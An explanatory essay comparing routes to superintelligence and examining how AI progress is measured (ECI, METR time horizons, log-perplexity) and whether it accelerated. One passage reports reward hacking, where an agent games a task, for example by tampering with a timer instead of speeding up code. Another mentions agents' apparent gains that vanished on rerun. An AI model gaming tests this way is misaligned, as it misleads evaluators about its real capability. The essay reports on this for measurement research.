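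Bostrom was more pessimistic. His argument, quoted in *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, starts with the risks of surgery. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal memory and attention. A healthy person would need a very large benefit to accept such risks, and most of the possible benefits are available by looking at a screen. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, which has a large region devoted to interpreting them. Extra data would not make anyone think faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that process it, which is nearly the whole brain. At that point they would have built an AI, which could just as well be housed outside a skull.

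One reader objected that Bostrom focused on input to the brain, when an implant could help with output, because people take in millions of bits per second but put out only a few. The objection is fair, and current trials all focus on output. But someone who could type ten times as fast would still have to think of what to type, and few researchers are held back mainly by their typing.

Brain implants also improve slowly. Developers can update the decoding software often, but better electrodes require another operation and usually another trial. Musk announced "high-volume" production for 2026. The head of a competing firm told The Debrief that she took this to mean hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands (*Neuralink reaches 21 patients*).

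### Human-machine teams and networks

People can also work with computers without surgery. Vinge suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments to encourage research on such teams, just as computer chess had encouraged research on AI.

Chess later provided a good test. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match in which he and his opponent could each consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust and which positions to examine more deeply. In 2014, a comment under *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* still cited teams of a competent player and a laptop as better than far more powerful computers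 alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is more likely to spoil a good move than to find a better one. There is no agreed date for when teams lost their advantage, but they kept it for at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory, and perhaps for close to twenty.

Chess may understate how long people will remain useful elsewhere. Its rules never change and every game has a clear result, whereas a scientist also has to decide which problems are worth solving. The pattern still casts some doubt on Vinge's claim, because the teams improved mainly through better programs, which eventually made the human partner unnecessary. This kind of amplification depends on progress in AI and may be a stage on the way to it.

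Much the same applies to Vinge's networks. Groups of people already do things that no individual could, such as designing an airliner, and they improve through better communication, better incentives and less bureaucracy. Bostrom thought it possible that the internet would one day become superintelligent. In 1993, Vinge thought it was advancing faster than any other amplification project he listed. Billions of people have since gone online and share knowledge far more quickly, but the network has not "woken up" in any sense Vinge would recognise. New institutions also tend to take years or decades to spread, because people have to agree to them and learn to use them. When a member of the *SRG 4* reading group proposed that organisations could keep getting smarter by adding better AI, another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

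### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation would copy a mind that already works, so its designers would not need a theory of intelligence. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom describes how technicians would preserve a brain, slice it thinly and photograph the slices under microscopes. Software would then trace the connections between neurons, combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a large computer. He thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

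In 2008, Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg published a roadmap for copying a human brain. It left open whether the copy would need only the connections and a simple model of each neuron, or also the chemistry inside the cells. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress since the roadmap and found that nobody has settled this question. It adopts the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, and an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If a user asked it about a childhood event that was not in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

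Brain mapping has advanced a long way. In September 2026, *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system from the Janelia research campus, Google and their partners. It covers all 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 500,000 times as many. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole (Zanichelli and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, online summary).

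Cost is one reason for the gap. Mapping the first worm's nervous system in the 1980s cost about $16,500 per neuron, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026). For small animals, the cost is now about $100 per neuron. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, it would have to fall to about one cent per neuron, a further 10,000-fold drop. Much of the expense comes from people checking the software's tracing, and a Google AI tool called PATHFINDER already cuts this work by a factor of about 80.

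A map also does not show how the neurons behave. Researchers need recordings from living brains to learn that, and they have not yet recorded every neuron at once in any animal. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, the best recordings cover only half of its roughly 300 neurons. Computing power is less of a problem. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of natural speed. But the simulation was not a copy of anyone's brain, because the team had to guess at the wiring from a brain scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells.

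Schons, who led the 2025 review, expects a good emulation of a fruit fly or a young fish within three to eight years. He expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s, costing about a billion dollars, and a human one in the late 2040s, costing tens of billions. His margins of error are wide, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that. He expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not preserve any particular person's memories. He also doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because many of the steps involve handling tissue and are limited by the speed of the chemistry.

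The first emulation might not surpass anyone. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a forum memo that draws on the 2025 review, estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips to run at normal human speed. At that rate, all the AI chips it forecasts for the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulated people. Most current brain models also leave out the changes in connections that let a brain learn, so a copy built the same way might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. If these problems were solved, however, emulations could become far more capable, because engineers could copy them, run them faster as chips improved, and test changes to their structure without surgery.

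### The case for AI, and what it leaves open

Bostrom's case for machines starts from the advantages digital minds could eventually have, which he lists in *Superintelligence* and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Besides running quickly and copying itself exactly, a digital mind could be much larger than a brain. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second at most, so they would take too long to cross a much larger brain, while signals between computer chips can travel at the speed of light. Developers could also give a machine specialised parts that people lack. Humans see effortlessly because a large part of the brain is dedicated to vision, but no part of it evolved for programming or engineering. A large group of identical copies could also share one goal, which would avoid much of the friction in human organisations.

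These are good reasons to think that machines could ultimately become more capable than biological brains. They do not show that AI will reach superhuman intelligence first, and an emulation would share most of these advantages. A processor that runs 10 million times as fast as a neuron, as in Bostrom's comparison, does not think 10 million times as fast as a brain, because the brain does an enormous number of things at once. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of computers.

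The better argument for AI as the most direct route is its short design cycle. Developers can change a training method, try it on a small model and see the result within days or weeks, and a major new model takes months. If each cycle on any route made minds 10% more capable, one cycle a year would multiply capability almost elevenfold in 25 years, while embryo selection would complete one cycle and raise it by 10%. Embryo selection would need a far larger gain per generation to compete, and the estimates above don't suggest a gain that large without iterated selection.

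Funding adds to AI's lead over brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, and the 2026 memo puts the field's annual funding in the low tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. This part of the lead is a choice, since spending as much on emulation would bring it closer. AI attracts the money partly because each improvement produces something to sell, whereas an emulation is worth little until it nearly works. Enhancing children's minds would still be slow with more funding, because the children would take just as long to grow up.

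One can reasonably doubt that AI is the most direct route. In 2014, Bostrom thought that emulation and biological enhancement would probably succeed after enough gradual progress in existing technologies, while the path to AI was less clear. Emulation would copy the human brain, which already works, whereas AI developers have no proof that their methods can reach human-level AI, and the whole approach could stall before then. Steady progress in language models has since weakened this objection by giving AI a gradual path too, but it is still unclear how far that path leads. Experts were divided on emulation even in 2014. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey in which 46% of respondents at conferences on artificial general intelligence chose emulation as one of the approaches likely to contribute most to human-level AI, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most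 cited AI researchers did.

The most direct route may not be the best one. Bostrom liked the idea of enhancing people first, so that wiser people would oversee the arrival of superhuman machines, although he expected smarter computer scientists to build those machines sooner. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than AI, but he came to doubt it. He feared that it would create "a rather sinister elite", and thought that a mind designed from scratch might turn out kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

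Embryo selection, implants and emulation all look slower than AI, mostly because each involves slow work on living tissue at some stage. Human-machine teams avoid that delay, so they are the only form of amplification that could plausibly reach superhuman performance before AI alone does. Vinge may be right about them, but most of the teams' improvement would come from the AI.

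## How is the pace of AI progress measured?

The claim that AI is advancing faster than ever can mean that each year's gain is larger than any earlier year's, that AI is improving exponentially (by the same percentage every year), or that the percentage itself is rising.

The time horizon, a popular measure, illustrates the difference between larger gains and a faster growth rate. It is the length of task, in hours of human work, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose it starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, roughly its average pace from 2019 to 2025. It rises to two hours, then four, eight and sixteen, gaining one hour, then two, four and eight. Each gain is larger than the last, but the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would rise only if the doubling time shrank, for instance from seven months to five to three. Gains can increase even without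 exponential growth. A quantity that goes from 10 to 20 to 31 to 43 gains 10, then 11, then 12, while its percentage growth falls from 100% to 55% to 39%.

A rising growth rate may come from higher spending rather than from AI's contribution to its own progress. It is also hard to detect in a short, noisy record, because a flexible curve can fit past data better than a straight line by following the noise. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, therefore judges curves by how well they predict later results. The group fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each record. It measured how far each curve missed the results of the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

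### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. It can track progress only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. It relies on item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have taken different exams. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

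σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5, because *θ* − *b* is zero. The chance rises to σ(1.5), or 82%, at an ability of 2, and to σ(3), or 95%, at an ability of 3. The first increase in ability adds 32 percentage points, but the second, equal increase adds only 13. So when scores rise more slowly near the top of a test, progress has not necessarily slowed.

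The ECI treats each benchmark as a single question, so the formula gives a model's expected score on that benchmark. Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or discriminations beforehand, so a program adjusts them all together until the formula reproduces the published scores as closely as possible. Two models can get comparable ECI scores without taking the same benchmarks, as long as other models link those benchmarks by taking both.

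The scale's units are arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7. So it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

The index covers only abilities that people have tested, and a single number doesn't show how uneven those abilities are. Benchmark designers also favour questions whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI warns that its evidence on acceleration comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where automatic checking also makes reinforcement learning easier. AI may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to check.

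### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in 2025 to measure progress in a more intuitive unit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

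Agents usually do worse on longer tasks. METR fits a smooth curve to the results and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%. The curve has the same shape as the ECI's:

σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, 73% for a one-hour task and 27% for a four-hour task.

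A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

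The people in these comparisons are new to each task, like a contractor on the first day of a job, and someone who already knows the code would often be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons inferred from benchmarks are dozens of times longer than those OpenAI and Google see in their own work.

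The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the January 2026 suite of 228 tasks. Of the 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, only five had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729 minutes.

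Changing the tasks also changes the result. When METR moved from its 2025 suite to the new one, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Together with smaller shifts, these changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than individual horizons. If every task really takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is correct. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the times for those tasks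 would be too short compared with those for easier ones, which could distort the doubling time as well.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In METR's newer estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two years later, had one of about an hour. Some of that growth came from crossing the range where longer tasks were barely harder.

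### Log-perplexity

Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average error a model makes when predicting each fragment of a text it has not seen before. The error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct fragment. This measure requires no test questions or data on how long tasks take humans.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If each word is one fragment, a model might give "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The errors are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average is 2.30. Since e^2.30 is about 10, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. If a better model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.16 and the other words the same probabilities, the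 average falls to 1.61, which is like choosing among five.

Log-perplexity shows small improvements that a pass mark would miss, and it has no perfect score that models soon reach. It has a lower limit, because even an ideal reader couldn't predict all text perfectly, but nobody knows exactly what that limit is. Comparing models also requires testing them on the same text. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5 on unseen code. Raschka finds it fascinating how well the figures match people's impressions of the models' usefulness.

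Even so, it is unclear what new tasks a model could complete if its log-perplexity fell by 0.1. The measure also leaves out whatever developers add after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the ECI and o3 scored 149, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

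Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so someone who tracked only pretraining loss would have seen almost no progress between the two models. The reverse could also happen, since a sudden improvement in pretraining might coincide with smaller gains from later training. Log-perplexity is good evidence about pretraining, but a claim about AI as a whole also needs a measure of the finished models.

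### Does ability have a natural scale?

Plotted against time, the ECI rises in a fairly straight line, while the time horizon rises more and more steeply. The two graphs largely show the same improvement, because the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the ECI.

Showing that progress has sped up requires comparing the sizes of gains on a scale where one unit always means the same amount of improvement. As far as anyone knows, ability has no such scale, unlike length. A student who scores 90 on a French exam is probably better at French than one who scores 45, but few teachers would say the first student is twice as good. If four models have abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, relabelling them 2, 4, 8 and 16 preserves their order but turns steady progress into exponential progress. Chalmers and Thorstad faced the same problem when they argued about whether intelligence could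 grow exponentially.

Treating the hours of a time horizon as units of ability leads to odd results, even though hours have a true zero and two hours is twice one hour. The METR researcher Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, one of about twelve. If hours were units of ability, AI would have gained more ability in those months than in its entire history up to Opus 4.5.

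A likely explanation is that people slow down sharply as a task approaches the limit of what they can do. Someone who finishes an easy crossword in ten minutes may need all weekend for a very hard one. Steady gains in an AI's ability could then appear as exponential growth in the hours people need for the tasks it can do. But employers pay for time, so an agent that can do tasks twice as long may be worth roughly twice as much. The time horizon may therefore be a better guide to economic value than to intelligence, although it is a rough guide to either because it is based on a narrow range of tidy tasks.

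This objection rules out any precise statement of how fast "AI capability" in general is growing, but researchers can still say which of two models is better at a given kind of task, or that the time horizon on a fixed set of tasks now doubles faster than it used to. A sharp bend in a line that had been straight for years is also informative, because a smooth change of scale would turn the line into a smooth curve.

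New tests can produce a sharp bend in the trend, however. Many benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, about when the first reasoning models did, and they separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older benchmarks. METR's suite changes in a similar way, from very short tasks to longer ones that require many correct steps in a row. If the same gain in ability raises scores more on these newer or longer tasks, steady progress will look like an acceleration. The ECI and METR's time horizon both bend upwards in 2024, but they may share this distortion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

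### Saturated tests and false successes

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. To estimate the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. When few such tasks remain, one or two results can move the estimate by many hours. Cotra described the suite as nearly saturated in March 2026. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

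The problem had worsened by June, when METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged the results consistent with the existing trend, but it relied partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic. Saturation can therefore hide an acceleration as easily as a slowdown.

Harder tests take more skilled work to make. If a task takes an expert two weeks, timing three experts on it takes six weeks of work, and some of the experts may fail. The designers also have to make sure the instructions are clear and the scoring is correct, which is harder when a task has many parts.

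Agents can also score well without doing the work, by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. This is called reward hacking. For example, an agent that has to make a program run faster might tamper with the timer instead. In its January 2026 update, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the tasks were easy to reward-hack. It also searches agents' runs for suspicious behaviour, by hand and with language models, and several people review the runs it flags. Missed hacks make an agent look more capable than it is, and they also make progress look faster if newer models are better at finding such flaws.

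Passing a benchmark can be misleading even when the model did not cheat. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code changes by recent agents, all of which had passed the automatic tests of a popular programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes.

### METR's newer measures

By November 2026, METR was trying to measure work that automatic tests handle badly. The title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended tasks that depend on judgement.

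In one of these, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these are closer to choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take months to confirm. But they require expert graders, who are slow and can disagree, a problem that automatic scoring had avoided. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

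METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the dollar budget at which people and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets but less on larger ones, because they tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then find few more. The measure addresses two weaknesses of the time horizon. Pass-or-fail scoring discards information about how well an agent did, and a task's length in human hours does not specify how much an agent may spend on computing or experiments.

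METR estimated the expenditure horizons of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. An agent with an expenditure horizon of $2,500 would get about a 1% improvement for that sum, just as people would. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR put their horizons between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs, which suggests that they had only picked lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

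The speedrun records training time in seconds, so it can show gains too small to change a pass-or-fail result. However, much of AI research has no single number to improve, and a developer may already have trained its model on a public contest like this one. The measure would also stop working if agents became better value than people at every budget, because there would be no budget at which the two were equal. METR notes that if this happened throughout the most advanced AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions.

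## Is AI advancing faster than ever?

On most broad measures that cover the period, AI progress sped up in 2024 and has since continued at roughly the new pace. The main exception is pretraining at OpenAI, where losses began to fall much faster in early 2026.

### The speed-up of 2024

The most careful test comes from Epoch AI, which in April 2026 compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results. It applied the curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a programming test. Progress sped up on all but the WeirdML index.

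On the three measures that sped up, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For the time horizon, a straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Companies release models more often now, which can look like faster progress even if ability rises at the same rate. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with scores filled in for the days between releases and reached the same conclusion.

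One of the eight curves was a hyperbola, *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*), which becomes infinite on the date *t*₀, a singularity in the mathematical sense. The pair of straight lines did better across the three measures, although several upward-bending curves also predicted individual measures well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Such curves are hard to tell apart over a short record. A hyperbola that will reach infinity in ten years and an exponential curve with the same starting height and slope differ by only about 2% after two years, but by a factor of four after nine. Under the index's formula, an infinite ECI would only mean that a model was certain to pass every test in the index.

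The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, which Epoch AI estimates as a 90% acceleration. In the same analysis, Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Estimates of the new pace vary with the method and the models included. Epoch AI has also estimated 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others, and *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year.

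The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a nearly constant rate since the first reasoning models. It rose 13.4 points between September 2024 and August 2025, and 12.5 points in the slightly shorter period between August 2025 and June 2026. Both work out at just under 15 points a year. An intelligence explosion would require the pace to keep rising, but on this index it has risen only once.

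WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, so the gains may not have carried over. If so, the speed-up may be narrower than the ECI implies. But WeirdML's results cover only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change of pace.

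### How fast is the time horizon growing?

METR's doubling times get shorter as the starting date gets later. The January 2026 figures come from METR. The February update comes from the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, which reports METR's new estimates for the two longer periods and adds its own estimate for the shortest. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) in a year.

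| Models released | Doubling time, January 2026 | Growth per year | Doubling time, February 2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 183 days | 4.0 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 123 days | 7.8 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 100 days (newsletter's estimate) | 13 times |

These periods overlap, so the figure for the whole record already includes the faster recent years. METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported it. Models released since then have made the evidence for a speed-up much stronger.

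The exact size of the speed-up is less certain. METR's January interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, or from about elevenfold down to fivefold growth a year. For the period since 2024, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. METR's older suite gives 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year, while the newer one gives 89 days, or about seventeenfold.

Estimates based on even shorter periods are more extreme. *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days for the six months up to February 2026. At that rate, the horizon would grow about 260-fold in a year. But the estimate depends on a few models, and the horizon of the most capable one, Claude Opus 4.6, is very uncertain. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June and considered the results consistent with the existing trend.

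The trend also depends on how reliable an agent has to be. Besides its horizon for tasks that an agent completes 50% of the time, METR publishes one for 80%. Readers discussing *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the two horizons had long grown at similar rates but have recently diverged. The doubling time at 50% is therefore no longer a safe guide to how quickly agents are becoming reliable, and reliability matters more to people who cannot easily check an agent's work.

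### OpenAI's pretraining losses

The sharpest recent change is in log-perplexity, the average error of a model's predictions on unseen text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives OpenAI's record. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, considers progress in prediction key to understanding progress in AI, because he thinks most other methods only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

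*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The lines meet in February 2026. Before then, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model equally uncertain. Its yearly reduction rose from 2% to about 14%. Steady growth in computing power would normally slow the decline, because each tenfold increase tends to reduce log-perplexity by less than the one before.

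METR has since estimated the speed-up as between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish-language report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The steeper trend line covers less than a year. METR left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit, so the sevenfold figure does not depend on a model the public cannot use.

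The lack of a matching change in broad measures of ability is a bigger puzzle. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own combined measure, the METR Capability Index, bends when the losses do. METR had thought such a bend likely, because a better predictor should be at least somewhat more capable.

Three METR researchers have proposed an explanation. Benchmark scores also depend on how well a model uses the text it writes before answering. Models can improve at this with little change in loss, and OpenAI's models have relied on each kind of improvement to different degrees over time. On this account, gains from longer reasoning may have slowed just as gains from pretraining picked up, leaving the overall pace about the same. This hypothesis comes from an informal research note, a format that METR says gets less review than its reports, but it fits the earlier record well. Mowshowitz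 (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on the ECI.

There are also doubts about the loss figures. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments after GPT-4 and before GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. If they do not, part of the flat stretch before 2026 might be misleading, but the change came too early to explain the 2026 drop. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, partly because recent models train more heavily on code and the test consists of code. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits the sample is small.

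Ivanov's results make Ord's explanation, a distortion due to code, less likely. He measured the log-perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web pages, code and miscellaneous text. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and his conclusions changed little whichever set he used. Ord could still be right if OpenAI changed its training mix more than the makers of those 19 models did.

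### What caused the speed-up in 2024?

Within a few months in 2024, developers started using much more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and companies used more compute for each answer. Epoch AI warns that, because these changes came so close together, its division between reasoning models and others does not isolate a single cause.

A shift in how developers used compute could explain a sudden change of pace. When a developer first adopts reinforcement learning on a large scale, the first compute used for it can bring large gains that more pretraining would not have. Growth in compute cannot be the whole explanation, because developers had already been increasing it rapidly and steadily for years.

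The losses of OpenAI's models support this account. If GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, most of OpenAI's progress between them came from work done after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the same pattern in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, he writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on measures such as the ECI but hardly changed the loss.

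Reinforcement learning is harder to separate from long reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, before the first reasoning models, and was unusually good at programming. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests that reinforcement learning had improved it without producing long chains of reasoning. The ECI scores offer some support. The best score among models without long reasoning rose only about 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then another 10 by February 2025. Progress among these models therefore sped up too, even though Epoch AI fits a single line of 6 points a year to them. Something other than long reasoning was probably already helping, though the scores are uncertain by several points and the last model in the series, GPT-4.5, was unusually large.

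Ivanov roughly estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its release date and its log-perplexity before further training. Among models with the same log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (plausibly 35% to 75%) came without improvements in pretraining. The models he studied date from January 2025 to July 2026, after the speed-up had begun. He is unsure whether the one-half estimate applies to the leading closed models.

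If developers get better scores mainly by spending more on each answer, progress could slow when that becomes too expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, so benchmark scores can exaggerate progress per dollar. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes a more optimistic view of progress on METR's tasks.

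A comment there proposes checking whether the cost of a run doubles faster than the time horizon does. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months. If the cost also doubles every four months, an agent costs the same per hour of human work it replaces, and longer tasks remain affordable wherever the shorter ones were. If the cost doubles every two months, it quadruples each time the horizon doubles, and agents eventually become more expensive than people. Higher spending would be a real cause of progress in either case, but it could continue for long only in the first.

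### Is it a one-time catch-up?

Some of these causes could be temporary. Suppose a developer starts by using 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. It can increase its reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold while only about doubling its total compute. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total. Progress would be unusually fast while reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining, and then slow down again.

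*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* describes this as a plausible cause of the recent trend. It estimates that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in xAI's Grok 4, and possibly in GPT-5, both released in mid-2025. If the extra growth stopped soon afterwards, it would have moved the older trend forward by less than a year. For example, a year of four-month doublings produces three doublings, which would have taken 21 months at the older rate of seven months each. AI would therefore end up nine months ahead of the old trend.

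The speed-up on the ECI has already lasted too long to fit that estimate. If the best score had kept rising by 8 points a year after April 2024, it would have reached about 145 by June 2026. It actually reached 162, more than two years ahead of the old trend. This does not directly refute the original estimate, which was about time horizons, but it shows that a one-time effect, if this is one, can be large. The best score has also not returned to its old rate of growth since reinforcement learning supposedly caught up in 2025.

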